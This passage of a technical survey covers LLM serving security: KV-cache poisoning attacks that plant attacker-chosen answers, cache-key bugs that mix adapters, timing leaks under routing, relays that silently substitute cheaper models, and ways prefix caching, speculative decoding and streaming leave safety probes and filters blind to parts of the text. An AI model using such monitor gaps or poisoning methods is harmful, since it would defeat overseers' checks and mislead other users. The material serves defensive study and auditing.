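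The attack is less applicable if the operator processes each document separately before storing it, because no user's text then precedes the document. Giving each trust domain its own cache limits the attack to users in the same domain. Recomputing more of the reused values also helps, but it reduces the time saved by caching. With half of the reused values recomputed, the attack still produced the chosen answer 39% of the time on average. With 80% recomputed, this fell to between 11.5% and 13%, but the recomputation overhead was about three and a half times that at 20%.

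*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (Zhu, Jung and Szyller, 2026) applies the idea to systems that store a model's reasoning and reuse it for later questions. The attacker needs only the chat interface, not a copy of the model. The attack succeeded in up to 79% of cases when a later user asked the exact question the attacker expected, and in 16 to 46% when the question was only related. A popular detector of malicious instructions flagged 1% of the stored responses. Unlike the shared document in HIJACKKV, these responses state the attacker's answer in their text, so fact-checking might catch some that the detector missed.

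### When a second cache layer drops part of the key

Large services often run a second cache outside the engines so that one machine can reuse what another has computed. A program called a connector links the engine to this shared cache and computes a new key for each entry. If the connector leaves out information that the engine's key included, requests that had different keys in the engine can get the same key in the shared cache.

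Suppose two shops use the same base model with different adapters, and their prompts begin with the same standard instructions. Each engine keeps the adapters' cache entries separate, but the shared layer receives the same tokens and model name for both shops. It may therefore give the second shop values computed with the first shop's adapter, without the server reporting an error.

In *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) read the code of three vLLM connectors: LMCache's, the one for Mooncake, and vLLM's own file-based one. All three left out the adapter, the version and precision of the model's weights, and the cache salt. They then ran tests with vLLM 0.9.2 and two releases of SGLang.

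| Missing from the shared key | What differed in the test | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Two adapters trained to label film reviews in opposite ways | Accuracy fell from 94% to 64% |
| Version of the weights | Two versions of a model with the same opposite training | On vLLM, accuracy fell by 14.3 percentage points for the smallest model and 1.4 for the largest |
| Precision of the weights | The same model with its weights rounded more coarsely | 34 of 40 replies changed, but accuracy did not fall significantly |
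| Number format of the stored values | Two SGLang workers with different formats | Accuracy on reasoning questions fell to zero |
| Cache salt | Requests with different salts, or with none | One user's request reused another's entries |

The first two tests used models trained to disagree, so they show how bad the effect can be. When a base model and its instruction-tuned version shared a cache, accuracy stayed at 94%. The 1.4-point loss for the largest model could also be due to chance. Sharing a cache may therefore do little harm when a company runs similar versions of one model, but it could do a lot when customers' adapters follow opposing rules.

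Such mix-ups are more common when machines read from the shared cache more often. In a test designed to maximize them, 83.5% of requests received values from the wrong configuration, compared with 1.5% when each machine's own cache was already warm. Updates are risky because a new machine's own cache starts empty. In one simulated update, all 100 requests to a new machine received values from the old version of the model, and accuracy was 73%, compared with 92% with the repair.

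The reply is still correct when the salt is missing, because the stored values are the ones the model would have computed anyway. But trust domains are no longer separated, so timing attacks become possible again, even from a different machine. An operator who follows Sun and Xiao's advice to give each trust domain its own salt must confirm that the shared layer uses it too. SGLang 0.5.20 kept salted requests apart in both layers, but the older release 0.5.8.post1 did not.

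The researchers' repair adds a fingerprint of the missing information to the shared key:

key = f(tokens, H(adapter, precision, version, format, salt))

where f is the connector's existing way of computing keys. Every machine must identify the same item in the same way, or legitimate reuse stops. The identity must also change when the item does. SGLang 0.5.20 identified an adapter by its name and location, so when the researchers replaced the adapter's weights without renaming it, the engine continued to use values from the old one. The repair for SGLang computes the fingerprint from the adapter's contents instead. The connector must also use the same fingerprint when it stores an entry and when it looks one up.

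In tests on both engines, the repair stopped all the unsafe reuse the researchers had identified and kept the legitimate reuse. It changed the delay for a cache hit by at most 0.34 milliseconds, less than the variation between runs. The main drawback is the extra storage, because the shared layer now keeps a separate copy for each configuration. Twelve prefixes took up 214 megabytes for one configuration and 856 for four. When the copies no longer fitted in the cache, time to first token rose from 24 to 65 milliseconds and throughput fell from 42 to 15 requests per second.

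Song and colleagues also built a tool that changes one setting at a time and reports when the stored values change but the key does not. The tool tests only the settings on its list, so an operator who starts using a new kind of adapter or number format has to add it to the list.

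## How does request routing change what leaks and which model answers?

A router's choice among copies of one model affects how much one customer can learn about another's text. Some routers also choose among different models, or among servers that run one model in different configurations. The choice of model affects whether a customer gets the system the provider tested.

### Sending a request to the machine that holds its prefix

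Suppose a service runs a model on four machines, and one of them has the law firm's merger agreement in its cache. If the router ignores the caches and spreads requests evenly, the firm's next question about the agreement has a one in four chance of reaching that machine. Cache-aware routing sends each request to the machine with the longest matching prefix, so the firm's next question will normally hit the cache. But the router also sends a rival's copy of the agreement to that machine, so the rival doesn't need to know which machine it is.

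Sun and Xiao tested their queue attack on two and four copies of vLLM, each with its own GPU and cache. The attack detects whether a text is cached by measuring how much time the caching saves other requests in the queue. Those requests must wait on the same machine as the suspected text, so the attacker first had to work out which of its requests shared a machine. The table gives the one-shot advantage, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test, with the servers running at a quarter and half of their capacity.

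| Machines | Routing | Copies of the suspected text sent | Advantage, 1,024-token text | Advantage, 4,096-token text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cache-aware | One | 0.87 to 0.88 | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| 4 | Cache-aware | One | 0.60 to 0.71 | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| 2 | In turn, ignoring the cache | One | 0.45 | Not reported |
| 4 | In turn, ignoring the cache | One | 0.02 to 0.11 | Not reported |
| 2 | In turn, ignoring the cache | One per machine | 0.74 to 0.75 | 0.82 to 0.84 |
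| 4 | In turn, ignoring the cache | One per machine | 0.34 to 0.41 | 0.62 to 0.74 |

With cache-aware routing, long texts were almost as easy to detect on four machines as on one. The attack was weaker on two newer GPUs that process up to four times as many tokens per step by default. The attacker's advantage on those GPUs for a 4,096-token text was 0.90 at a quarter of capacity and 0.75 at half.

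### Why ignoring the cache is a poor defence

Routing that ignores the cache makes a single attempt much less reliable, but it reduces the benefit for honest users by the same factor. Sun and Xiao call this dilution. If a request reaches a machine with the cached text with probability π, then

expected saving = π × saving from a hit

If a router spreads requests uniformly over four machines and only one has the text cached, the probability π that a request reaches that machine is 1/4. A cache hit on 1,024 tokens saved about 68 milliseconds in tests, so an honest user would save 68 / 4 = 17 milliseconds on average. With 100 machines, the average would be 0.68 milliseconds.

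The measured advantages roughly fit this rule. On two machines, half of the cache-aware result for 1,024 tokens is about 0.44, and the single attempt reached 0.45. On four machines, a quarter of the cache-aware result is 0.15 to 0.18, but the attack did worse because the router put the attacker's text on the victim's machine in only 13% of trials.

Repetition undoes the dilution for both sides. With N machines and i requests routed at random, the chance that at least one reaches a particular machine is

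1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁱ

If requests are routed at random among four machines, a template is cached on an average of 25% of them after one request, 68% after four and 90% after eight. A popular template therefore spreads to most of the machines, where honest users can reuse it and an attacker can detect it. A document that only one firm uses stays on few machines, so the firm loses most of the saving from caching.

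Routing that ignores the cache also loses hits on customers' own earlier text, which accounted for almost all hits in Alibaba's records. A provider that wants isolation would do better to combine cache-aware routing with a separate cache salt for each trust domain. Each customer's requests then go to the machines that hold that customer's text and never match anyone else's.

If the machines share one pool of cached keys and values, spreading requests across them no longer dilutes the leak, because a request can hit any cached entry whichever machine serves it. Sun and Xiao did not measure their attack on such a pool. Their limit on what an attacker can infer about unknown text also does not cover routers that choose a machine from a hash of the prompt, because the prompt's content then affects which machine serves the request as well as cache lookups.

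### What OpenAI's cache key separates

Developers can use the request field prompt_cache_key to label requests that belong together. On models before GPT-5.6, the label influences which machine OpenAI sends a request to but does not guarantee a particular machine.

A routing label is a hint about which machine should handle a request. A cache salt is part of the lookup itself, so requests with different salts miss each other's entries even on the same machine. Different routing labels don't guarantee different machines, as Fahey warned. Suppose a relay gives each of its 1,000 customers a separate label, and the provider spreads them evenly over 50 machines. Each machine then serves about 20 customers, and if the label only affects routing, any of them could still hit another's cached text. Busy labels make the separation less predictable, because some of their requests overflow to other machines.

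From GPT-5.6 onwards, OpenAI handles cache routing automatically and recommends using the cache key field instead to keep separate cache accounts for a developer's customers. The cached token count a customer sees and the bill then depend only on requests with the same key.

However, according to OpenAI's guide to diagnosing cache misses, a changed key can be reported as a miss "without a physical cache miss". This suggests that the server may still reuse the stored attention keys and values while reporting and billing the request as a miss. Hiding the token count would stop the specific attack that Sun and colleagues demonstrated through a relay, because that attack relied on the count. But if the server does reuse the stored data, the first token could still arrive early, and requests further back in the queue could still finish sooner. A relay therefore should not treat the key as equivalent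 to a salt.

### Requests that reach the wrong servers

The same diagnostic guide lists a change of model as another possible cause of a cache miss. OpenAI says the model may change because of routing, an A/B test (a trial of two versions on live traffic) or a fallback to another model. These are ordinary operating decisions, but a router can also change the model by mistake.

The best-documented case of misrouting occurred at Anthropic in August and September 2025. According to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), on August 5 Anthropic's router began wrongly sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a coming version of the service that could handle million-token prompts. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 made it much more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet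 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

Misrouting affected platforms and users unevenly. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud. The routing was also "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation were likely to go there too. Keeping a conversation on one server is normally useful because that server holds its cache, but here it concentrated the errors, so some users had consistently poor conversations while most noticed nothing.

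Anthropic corrected the routing logic on September 4, but the fix did not reach every platform until September 18. On September 12, its public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), described the problem as resolved and as affecting "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Customers learned about the 16% peak from the postmortem five days later.

#### Why the evaluations missed it

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics did not show the decline that users were reporting. McAllister explains that the evaluations were not sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

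A small share of misrouted requests is also hard to detect in an average score. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of a 1,000-question test correctly. Chance alone makes the score vary by about 1.3 percentage points (one standard error). If 0.8% of the questions, or eight, go to the wrong servers, the score can fall by at most 0.8 points. Even if 16% go to the wrong servers and those servers answer only 70% correctly, the score falls by just 1.6 points. A test run directly on a correctly configured server bypasses the router, so it cannot detect misrouting however many questions it has.

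Two other faults overlapped with the misrouting. A configuration error on some of Anthropic's TPU servers (TPUs are Google's AI chips) occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, which put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. On August 25 and 26, changes to the code that selects the next token exposed a compiler bug. A fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes dropped the most probable one, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could therefore work once and fail the next time. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one, accepting a small loss of efficiency. Because each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, the complaints did not point to a single cause.

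Privacy controls slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits when engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not examine the faulty replies. Anthropic also had no clear way to connect the sharp rise in complaints on August 29 to the load-balancing change made that day. A log of which server configuration answered each request would have helped without exposing any conversations.

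Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, where they can catch routing errors. It also promised better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who criticised the apparent lack of unit tests (small automatic checks of individual parts of a program) and objected that the remedies relied mainly on more evaluations. His criticism is fair for the compiler bug, because a test can compare the output with the known right answer from an exact method. But unit tests could miss misrouting, because each server may work as designed even when the combination is wrong.

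A configuration can also change in the product built around a model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced another set of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. One changed the default amount of reasoning, one was a caching optimisation that dropped earlier reasoning, and one altered the system prompt to shorten replies. The API was not affected, so testing the same model there would not have revealed these problems.

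### Relays that substitute another model

Anthropic's errors were accidental, but a relay can profit by routing requests to a cheaper model. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists March 2026 input prices for 16 commercial models, ranging from $0.05 to $5.00 per million tokens. A relay that charges for the most expensive model and uses the cheapest would pay 1% of the input cost of the model it charged for. The customer sees only the text of the reply and whatever model name the relay reports.

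*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined 10 commercial relays with a tool called GateScope. It found silent model substitutions, lost conversation history, charges that differed from published prices, and delays that were much steadier on some relays than on others. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial "shadow APIs", also reported deceptive claims about which model was answering.

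To identify which model is answering, GateScope sends mathematics problems, graduate-level science questions, questions about recent events and geographical puzzles. Each reply must list its reasoning steps and final answer in a fixed format. A classifier then compares features such as correctness and the number and length of the steps with those of replies known to come from each model. GateScope does not ask the model for its name, because a hidden instruction can make a cheap model give any name.

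A second test checks for changes during a 25-turn conversation. The user states a preference, changes it midway and asks about it at the end, with unrelated discussion in between. A relay that silently removes old messages to save tokens is likely to fail. GateScope also records the number of cached tokens, since a new model cannot reuse the old one's cache. A sudden drop can indicate a switch, but it can also happen when a cache entry is evicted or a request is routed to a different machine, so this signal must be combined with the others.

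#### What happens to safety evaluations

A safety evaluation measures how a particular model behaves in a particular configuration. Suppose the named model complies with 1% of harmful requests and a cheaper model complies with 20%. If a relay sends 15% of requests to the cheaper model, the customer's actual rate is

0.85 × 1% + 0.15 × 20% = 3.85%

This is almost four times the published rate, although most replies still come from the named model. The substitute could also be safer, but the customer can't tell that from an evaluation of a different model. Removing old messages can do similar damage even when the named model answers, for example if those messages include the developer's instructions about what the assistant must not do. A study that accesses a model through a relay may also attribute one model's failures to another.

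Services that openly route between models face a milder version of this problem because they know which models they use and can evaluate each one. They can also evaluate how the router chooses which requests to send to the weaker model.

### How well can a customer check which model answered?

Fang and colleagues' test, KBF, uses questions that one model answers consistently but other models often answer differently. The questions cover fairly obscure facts, because most models give the same answers about famous facts, and a model's answers about very obscure ones vary between attempts. The official model's answer need not be correct. If it always gives the height of a little-known dam as 43 metres when the real height is 47, a relay that answers 47 counts as a mismatch.

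In an experiment with four models, a model repeated its own recorded answers to such questions 84 to 93% of the time, while the other models gave the same answers 44 to 79% of the time. For common facts, other models matched up to 96% of the answers, so the models were hard to tell apart. For very obscure facts, even the original model repeated only 39 to 45% of its answers.

The auditor first measures how often the official model disagrees with its own earlier answers and sets a cautious upper limit on that rate, p₀. The auditor then puts the same questions to the relay. If k of n usable answers disagree, the test calculates

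p = P(X ≥ k), where X follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability p₀

and raises an alarm if p is below 0.05. For example, with p₀ = 15% and 100 answers, 20 mismatches would occur by chance about 11% of the time, so there is no alarm. Thirty mismatches would occur about once in 10,000 times.

Fang and colleagues tested KBF on every pairing of their 16 models in which the substitute was in the same price tier or a cheaper one. It detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of a model against itself. In further tests with different settings, such as system prompts and temperature, it detected all 60 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 30 checks. None of the four older methods in the same comparison detected every substitution without raising false alarms. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, excluding the cost of preparing the questions.

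The evidence on false alarms is thinner than the evidence on detection. KBF raised no false alarms in 46 checks, but even if the checks were all independent, the true rate could be as high as about 6% at 95% confidence. In a field test of 28 model endpoints on six relay platforms, KBF flagged seven, mostly expensive proprietary models. A 6% false-alarm rate would account for about two of these, so chance is unlikely to explain them all. A flag shows only that an endpoint's replies differ from the official model's by more than the official model's own replies vary. Substitution could cause this, but so might a hidden system prompt or more coarsely rounded weights. Fang and colleagues therefore present the flags as grounds for further investigation.

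A relay can make detection harder by substituting another model for only some requests. An auditor can estimate the share of substituted requests from the increase in the mismatch rate. For example, if the mismatch rate is 10% for the official model, 50% for the substitute and 16% for the relay, the relay probably substitutes (16 − 10) / (50 − 10) = 15% of requests. If the auditor doesn't know which substitute the relay uses, they can only estimate a range from a list of candidate models.

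In the most favourable simulation result, KBF detected substitution 95% of the time when a relay swapped the model on 15% of requests. A relay that substituted less often would have a better chance of passing. In the safety example above, sending only 10% of requests to the cheaper model would still raise the rate of harmful replies from 1% to 2.9%.

A relay might also recognise the test questions and forward them to the genuine model. GateScope's questions are fixed, so a relay could learn them. KBF's questions are harder to recognise because they look like ordinary requests and an auditor can generate new ones privately. However, the simulations assumed that the relay chooses at random which requests to substitute. A relay that sent short factual questions to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one could pass KBF every time.

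## What do safety monitors miss when a server skips work or sends text early?

The serving stack can weaken safety checks even when the router chooses the right model. Caching skips computation that some monitors depend on, and streaming can deliver text before a monitor has finished checking it.

### Monitors that read text and monitors that read internal states

A text monitor examines the prompt, the reply or both, and needs no access to the model. For example, Microsoft runs prompts and replies on its cloud through several classification models that look for harmful content. Another LLM can also act as the monitor, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that this can double the cost of the service if the monitor is as capable as the model it checks.

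An activation probe reads hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model produces for each token. The model computes these anyway, so the only extra work is the probe's own small calculation. The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average:

score = (1/n) · Σ w·xⱼ

where xⱼ is the hidden state of token j at one chosen layer, w is a list of learned weights and n is the number of tokens. Averaging dilutes a short harmful passage in a long prompt. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed a probe called MultiMax, which scores every token in several different ways and keeps only the highest score from each:

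score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is a transformed version of the hidden state, and each vₕ is a separate set of weights, called a head.

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro used as monitors, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A combined system that used Flash only when the probe was uncertain made fewer errors than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. Google has since deployed such probes in Gemini. However, the probes in the study did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor, and probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones.

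Probes also raise false alarms. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trace many of these to probes that rely on a few high-scoring tokens, so a technical term from chemistry or biology can trigger an alarm in a harmless text. Kramár and colleagues caution that their work does not fully address multi-turn conversations or jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

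### Why a cache hit leaves a probe without data

vLLM's design notes call prefix caching "almost a free lunch" because it leaves the model's outputs unchanged. But it does change which hidden states the engine produces. The KV cache keeps each token's keys and values but not the hidden states they came from. On a cache hit, the engine computes only the new tokens, so a probe gets no hidden states for the rest.

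When the support assistant's 1,000-token prompt hits the cache, the engine reuses 688 tokens, and a probe receives states for only the other 312. A text monitor is unaffected because the shop sends the whole prompt every time.

vLLM's *Enable Prefix Caching with Hidden-State I/O (Multi-round / Service Scenarios)* (2026), a proposal for a version of the engine that handles speech and images, gives a measured example. The engine returned hidden states for 57 tokens of a short prompt without prefix caching and for 25 with it. The missing 32 tokens correspond to two blocks of vLLM's default size.

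*ProbeX*, a small open-source project from 2026, measured how much monitoring is lost to prefix caching. It ran probes on vLLM and SGLang with openly available Llama and Qwen models. On a workload whose prompts shared a prefix, monitors that read tokens throughout the prompt got no states for 94.4% of those positions. Probes that read only the last token still worked, because the engine computes that token even when everything before it is cached. The last token's state was almost identical with and without caching, with a cosine similarity of 0.99997, where 1 means two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

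The 94.4% figure is for one workload and would differ on another. A probe meant to read the whole prompt misses roughly the share of tokens that comes from the cache, which is 69% for the support assistant and would be over 90% for OpenAI's example of an agent that makes many tool calls. ProbeX did not test any provider's own monitors, and a provider that controls its engine may already store what its probes need.

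According to vLLM's documentation, the engine ignores the prefix cache and recomputes the whole prompt when a customer asks for the probability of each prompt token, because this also requires fresh computation at every position. For pooling models, which condense a text into an embedding or a classification, the same guide lists prefix caching as newly available for those that use only the last token. Support for other kinds is still in progress.

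#### When the gap matters

The engine must have computed the cached tokens earlier, so a probe that was running then has already scored them. Monitoring fails if that score is not carried over to the next request. Suppose a MultiMax head gives its highest score, 4.1, to a token in the cached part of a prompt and at most 0.5 to any new token. The head's score for the whole prompt is 4.1, but a probe that receives only the new tokens reports 0.5. An averaging probe can err in either direction, depending on whether the cached text would have raised or lowered the average. If the provider has added or retrained a probe since the text was cached, the current probe has never scored that text.

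New tokens carry some information about the cached ones because attention lets the model draw on everything earlier in the prompt, so a probe on the last token can work. In ProbeX's tests, such a probe reached an AUC of 0.994 on XSTest, a set of short prompts in which harmful and harmless requests use similar wording.

But a single state may not capture a detail in a long document. In *Speculative Probing*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) hid personal data in half of a set of documents of up to 2,048 tokens. A probe that read a single list of numbers per document correctly identified whether the document contained personal data 72% of the time, while MultiMax was right on all 100 test documents. The paper calls the weaker probe a last-token probe but also describes its input as an average over tokens, so the test does not cleanly measure what the last token holds.

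In another of the paper's tests, which gave a clearer result, probes had to detect whether a user's request contradicted the system prompt. On three Qwen models, a last-token probe was 78 to 82% accurate, while MultiMax was 91 to 94% accurate. The two probes read different layers, which may explain part of the difference. Still, an operator who switches to last-token probes to avoid the caching problem should expect to lose accuracy on some tasks.

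### Restoring coverage of cached text

Recomputing every prompt in full gives the probe all its data, but in ProbeX's tests it cut throughput by a factor of about 2.2. An operator could limit the slowdown by recomputing only a sample of requests, or only those from accounts under review, but the probe would still miss data from the other requests.

#### Storing hidden states

The engine can also keep the hidden states together with the keys and values. Several systems already do this for other reasons. For example, some speech models pass hidden states from the part that composes a reply to the part that speaks it, and they fail if states are missing. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching in Omni Models* describes storing hidden states in ordinary memory under the same block numbers as the KV cache. When a new prompt matches a cached block, the server looks up that block's hidden states and joins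 them to the newly computed ones. The combined states should be identical to those the model would have produced without caching.

LMCache's *Hidden states* describes a similar store, which is off by default, and warns that without it later stages receive "truncated or wrong activations". LMCache drops a block's hidden states when it evicts the block's keys and values, but the hidden states also have their own memory limit, so they can disappear while the keys and values remain. A probe that relied on this store could therefore miss blocks when memory ran short, unless the operator detected the missing states and recomputed them.

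Hidden states take up a lot of space. In *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, Schmitt-Ulms calculates that four layers of states from an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model take 268 megabytes for a text of about 8,000 tokens. For the same text, a model with 32 layers and eight key-value heads of size 128 per layer needs about 1.07 gigabytes of KV cache. Storing one layer of hidden states of the same width alongside that cache would therefore increase storage by about 6%, and storing four layers would increase it by 25%.

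Earlier tools for extracting hidden states from vLLM often had to turn prefix caching off. Since version 0.18.0, vLLM can store hidden states in the same paged memory as the KV cache, so extraction works with prefix caching on. But the new system is not designed for live monitoring. It saves the states of prompt tokens only and writes them to disk, and vLLM's documentation lists training draft models and analysing a model offline as uses. It also has to be configured as the server's speculative decoding method, so an operator who uses it may have to give up the speedup from actual speculative decoding.

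#### Storing scores

A probe's results take up far less space than the states it reads. For MultiMax, the highest score in a whole prompt is simply the higher of two numbers:

max(all tokens) = max(max(cached tokens), max(new tokens))

An engine could therefore reproduce the full result exactly, without recomputation, by storing each head's highest score with every cache block. With ten heads and four bytes per number, this would take 40 bytes per block, compared with about 131,000 bytes to store one layer of hidden states for 16 tokens. An averaging probe would need only the sum of its scores and the number of tokens. These storage reductions follow from the formulas, but neither ProbeX nor the engines' documentation reports a test of the method.

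The stored scores are correct only while the model, the preceding text and the probe stay the same. An exact prefix match guarantees the same preceding text, but systems that reuse a passage anywhere in a prompt do not, so their stored scores would be approximate. Each cache entry also has to identify the probe version. Otherwise, the engine could combine scores from the old and new probes, much as shared caches mixed up adapters when their keys left out the adapter's identity. The operator could clear the cache after retraining a probe, though cache misses would rise temporarily.

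SafeKV, by Chu and colleagues, stores privacy labels with cached prefixes and checks them at every lookup. A safety monitor could work similarly if the engine treated a block as a cache miss until a probe had scored it.

#### Reading the cache itself

A probe may be able to detect harmful prompts directly from the cached keys. *AnchorKV* (2026) compared the average keys of harmful and harmless prompts at one layer of a model and used the difference to classify unseen prompts, with an AUC of 0.996. AnchorKV uses this signal to decide which tokens to keep when it compresses the cache, so its value for monitoring is untested. But the result suggests that a probe trained on keys could cover cached text without recomputation or extra storage.

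Prefix caching can also reduce the overhead of monitoring. *Prefix Probing* (2025) detects harmful content by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to prepared sets of prefixes. The engine can reuse cached keys and values for this comparison, so the method adds almost no inference overhead. It works on any engine with prefix caching.

### Why reading hidden states can slow a model down

Even when the engine computes every token, copying out the hidden states can add a lot of overhead. The CPU would normally have to start thousands of small GPU programs for every output token. Engines avoid most of this work with CUDA graphs, which record the whole sequence so the GPU can replay it by itself.

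Monitors usually read hidden states with a hook, a piece of Python code that runs when the model reaches a certain layer. Python code cannot run inside a CUDA graph, which is a recorded sequence of GPU programs, so the engine has to turn CUDA graphs off and start each program separately. ProbeX found that this increased the time per output token by 194% on vLLM and 76% on SGLang when the server handled one request at a time. With larger batches, each step does more arithmetic, so the fixed time needed to start the programs is a smaller share of the total.

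*vLLM-Lens*, a research tool that uses such hooks, reports a slowdown of about 20% compared with ordinary vLLM, much smaller than ProbeX's figures. The workload probably explains the difference, since ProbeX's figures come from the least favourable batch size. *vLLM Hook v0* (2026) adds a plug-in that reads selected internal states without changing the reply, because vLLM gives only limited access to them.

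ProbeX avoids the slowdown by making the copying part of the recorded sequence. It adds a small GPU operation that copies one layer's hidden states to a fixed place in memory. This added about 0% to the time per output token, and the probe was as accurate as before.

*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents DMI-Lib, a more general system that lets an operator place collection points almost anywhere in the model. Each point copies data into a reserved buffer on the GPU, and a separate program moves the data to ordinary memory while the model keeps running. According to ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, DMI-Lib works during both prefill and decode and, in a matched test, collected about 13 times as much data per token as vLLM's built-in feature.

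*SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group, describes a complete monitor rather than a collection tool. A small classifier reads hidden states while the model writes and continuously estimates whether the user's question has a harmful purpose, whether the reply is becoming unsafe, and whether the reply contains made-up facts. Ant Group has released versions for 29 open models and connected the monitor to vLLM and SGLang.

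| System | Method | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hooks, as measured by ProbeX | CUDA graphs turned off | 194% more time per output token on vLLM and 76% more on SGLang, with one request at a time |
| vLLM-Lens | Hooks | About 20% slower than ordinary vLLM |
| ProbeX | Copying inside the CUDA graph | About 0% |
| DMI-Lib | Copying inside the CUDA graph, then export to ordinary memory | 0.4 to 6.8% in offline batches, about 6% in online serving |
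| SingProbe | Classifier built into the engine | Less than 0.5% |

SingProbe adds less overhead than DMI-Lib partly because, as a monitor inside the engine, it only has to output a few scores. DMI-Lib exports the underlying data, and the connection between the GPU and the rest of the machine limits how fast it can do so. When the model produces data faster than the connection can carry them, the operator must either pause the model or drop the data of some requests. Dropping data would prevent a safety monitor from checking those requests when the server is busiest.

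SingProbe also depends less on cached text than MultiMax does. Its training ties the estimate of the user's purpose to the end of the question, and the other two estimates to the reply. The engine normally recomputes the end of the question and generates a new reply even after a cache hit.

Operators often save memory by rounding a model's weights more coarsely, which slightly changes the hidden states and can also affect probes. ProbeX found that four common rounding methods left its probes intact, but a crude four-bit method lowered the AUC of a privacy probe by 0.23. A check that compares the probe's weights with a fresh estimate identified every failure in 53 configurations without a false alarm. However, those same configurations had motivated the check, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

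### Monitoring with speculative decoding

Speculative decoding makes some safety methods harder to use, such as those that change the main model's token probabilities during decoding to steer it away from harmful text. The draft mechanism does not account for these changes, so the main model rejects more of its proposed tokens. If the draft gives a token a probability of 0.5 and steering lowers the main model's probability from 0.4 to 0.1, the chance of acceptance falls from 80% to 20%. The provider then loses much of the speedup.

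A probe that scored every hidden state would include text that never becomes part of the reply, because the main model computes hidden states for draft tokens that it then rejects. In the support assistant's reply, the model processed the draft "within 14" before replacing "14" with "30".

*SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the safety check part of the verification step. A small draft model proposes a segment of text, such as one step of reasoning, and the main model gives it a quality score. A small classifier attached to the main model reads the hidden state at the end of the segment and adds a safety score. The main model has to process the segment anyway, so the safety score needs no additional pass.

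If the safety score is too low, SafeSpec discards the segment, inserts a reminder to consider whether the text is harmful, and has the draft model write several alternatives. It continues with the one that scores highest for safety. If each alternative has a probability p of being safe, the chance that at least one of K alternatives is safe is

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.3 and five independent attempts, that is about 83%. Going back to an earlier point and adding the reminder are both meant to raise p so that fewer attempts are needed.

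With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, SafeSpec reduced the attack success rate by 15% while keeping a 2.06x speedup on harmless requests. Adding safety instructions to the prompt, which is also compatible with speculative decoding, left attack success rates above 30%.

SafeSpec has drawbacks that the speedup does not reflect. It accepts segments that score well instead of applying the exact acceptance rule, so its replies may not follow the main model's distribution. Retries are limited, and the best alternative may still be unsafe. The server must also hold each segment until the check is complete, because it cannot retract text the user has already received.

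Speculative Probing uses the draft mechanism as the monitor. Some recent models, including Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-V4, come with a small extra layer, called the draft layer, that predicts several tokens ahead. This layer keeps its own keys and values for the whole text. Zhang and colleagues add one or more learned vectors to the end of the text, run the draft layer on them, and classify the output. The method trains only about 8,000 to 20,000 parameters per task and leaves the base model and draft layer unchanged.

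The monitor runs after each verification step and reads only tokens that the main model has accepted. It then discards its own entries so that they don't affect later drafts. Zhang and colleagues estimate that each additional monitoring task adds less than 1% overhead. In the test with hidden personal data, the method and MultiMax both scored 100% accuracy. In the test with contradictory instructions, the method's simplest version scored 88 to 91% on the Qwen models, between the last-token probe and MultiMax.

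This approach could also close much of the prefix-cache gap. The draft layer's attention covers every earlier token, so if the engine stores that layer's keys and values with the prefix, the monitor doesn't need fresh hidden states for cached text. The monitor would then have access to the whole prompt with the low overhead of a last-token probe. Zhang and colleagues tested accuracy and overhead, but not the benefit for cached text.

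### When the verdict arrives after the text

A text filter needs some text to judge, but a model that streams its reply produces only a few tokens at a time. The server can hold each piece until the filter has checked it, which makes the user wait, or it can send the text immediately while the filter runs in parallel. If the server sends the text immediately, the user may read a harmful passage before the filter flags it.

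Microsoft and Amazon each offer a slower and a faster mode for filtering streamed text, and both use the slower one by default. Microsoft calls its faster mode the Asynchronous Filter. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes synchronous and asynchronous modes for Amazon Bedrock's filters, which it calls guardrails.

| Service and mode | When the user receives the text | What happens if the filter finds a violation | Drawback |
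|---|---|---|---|
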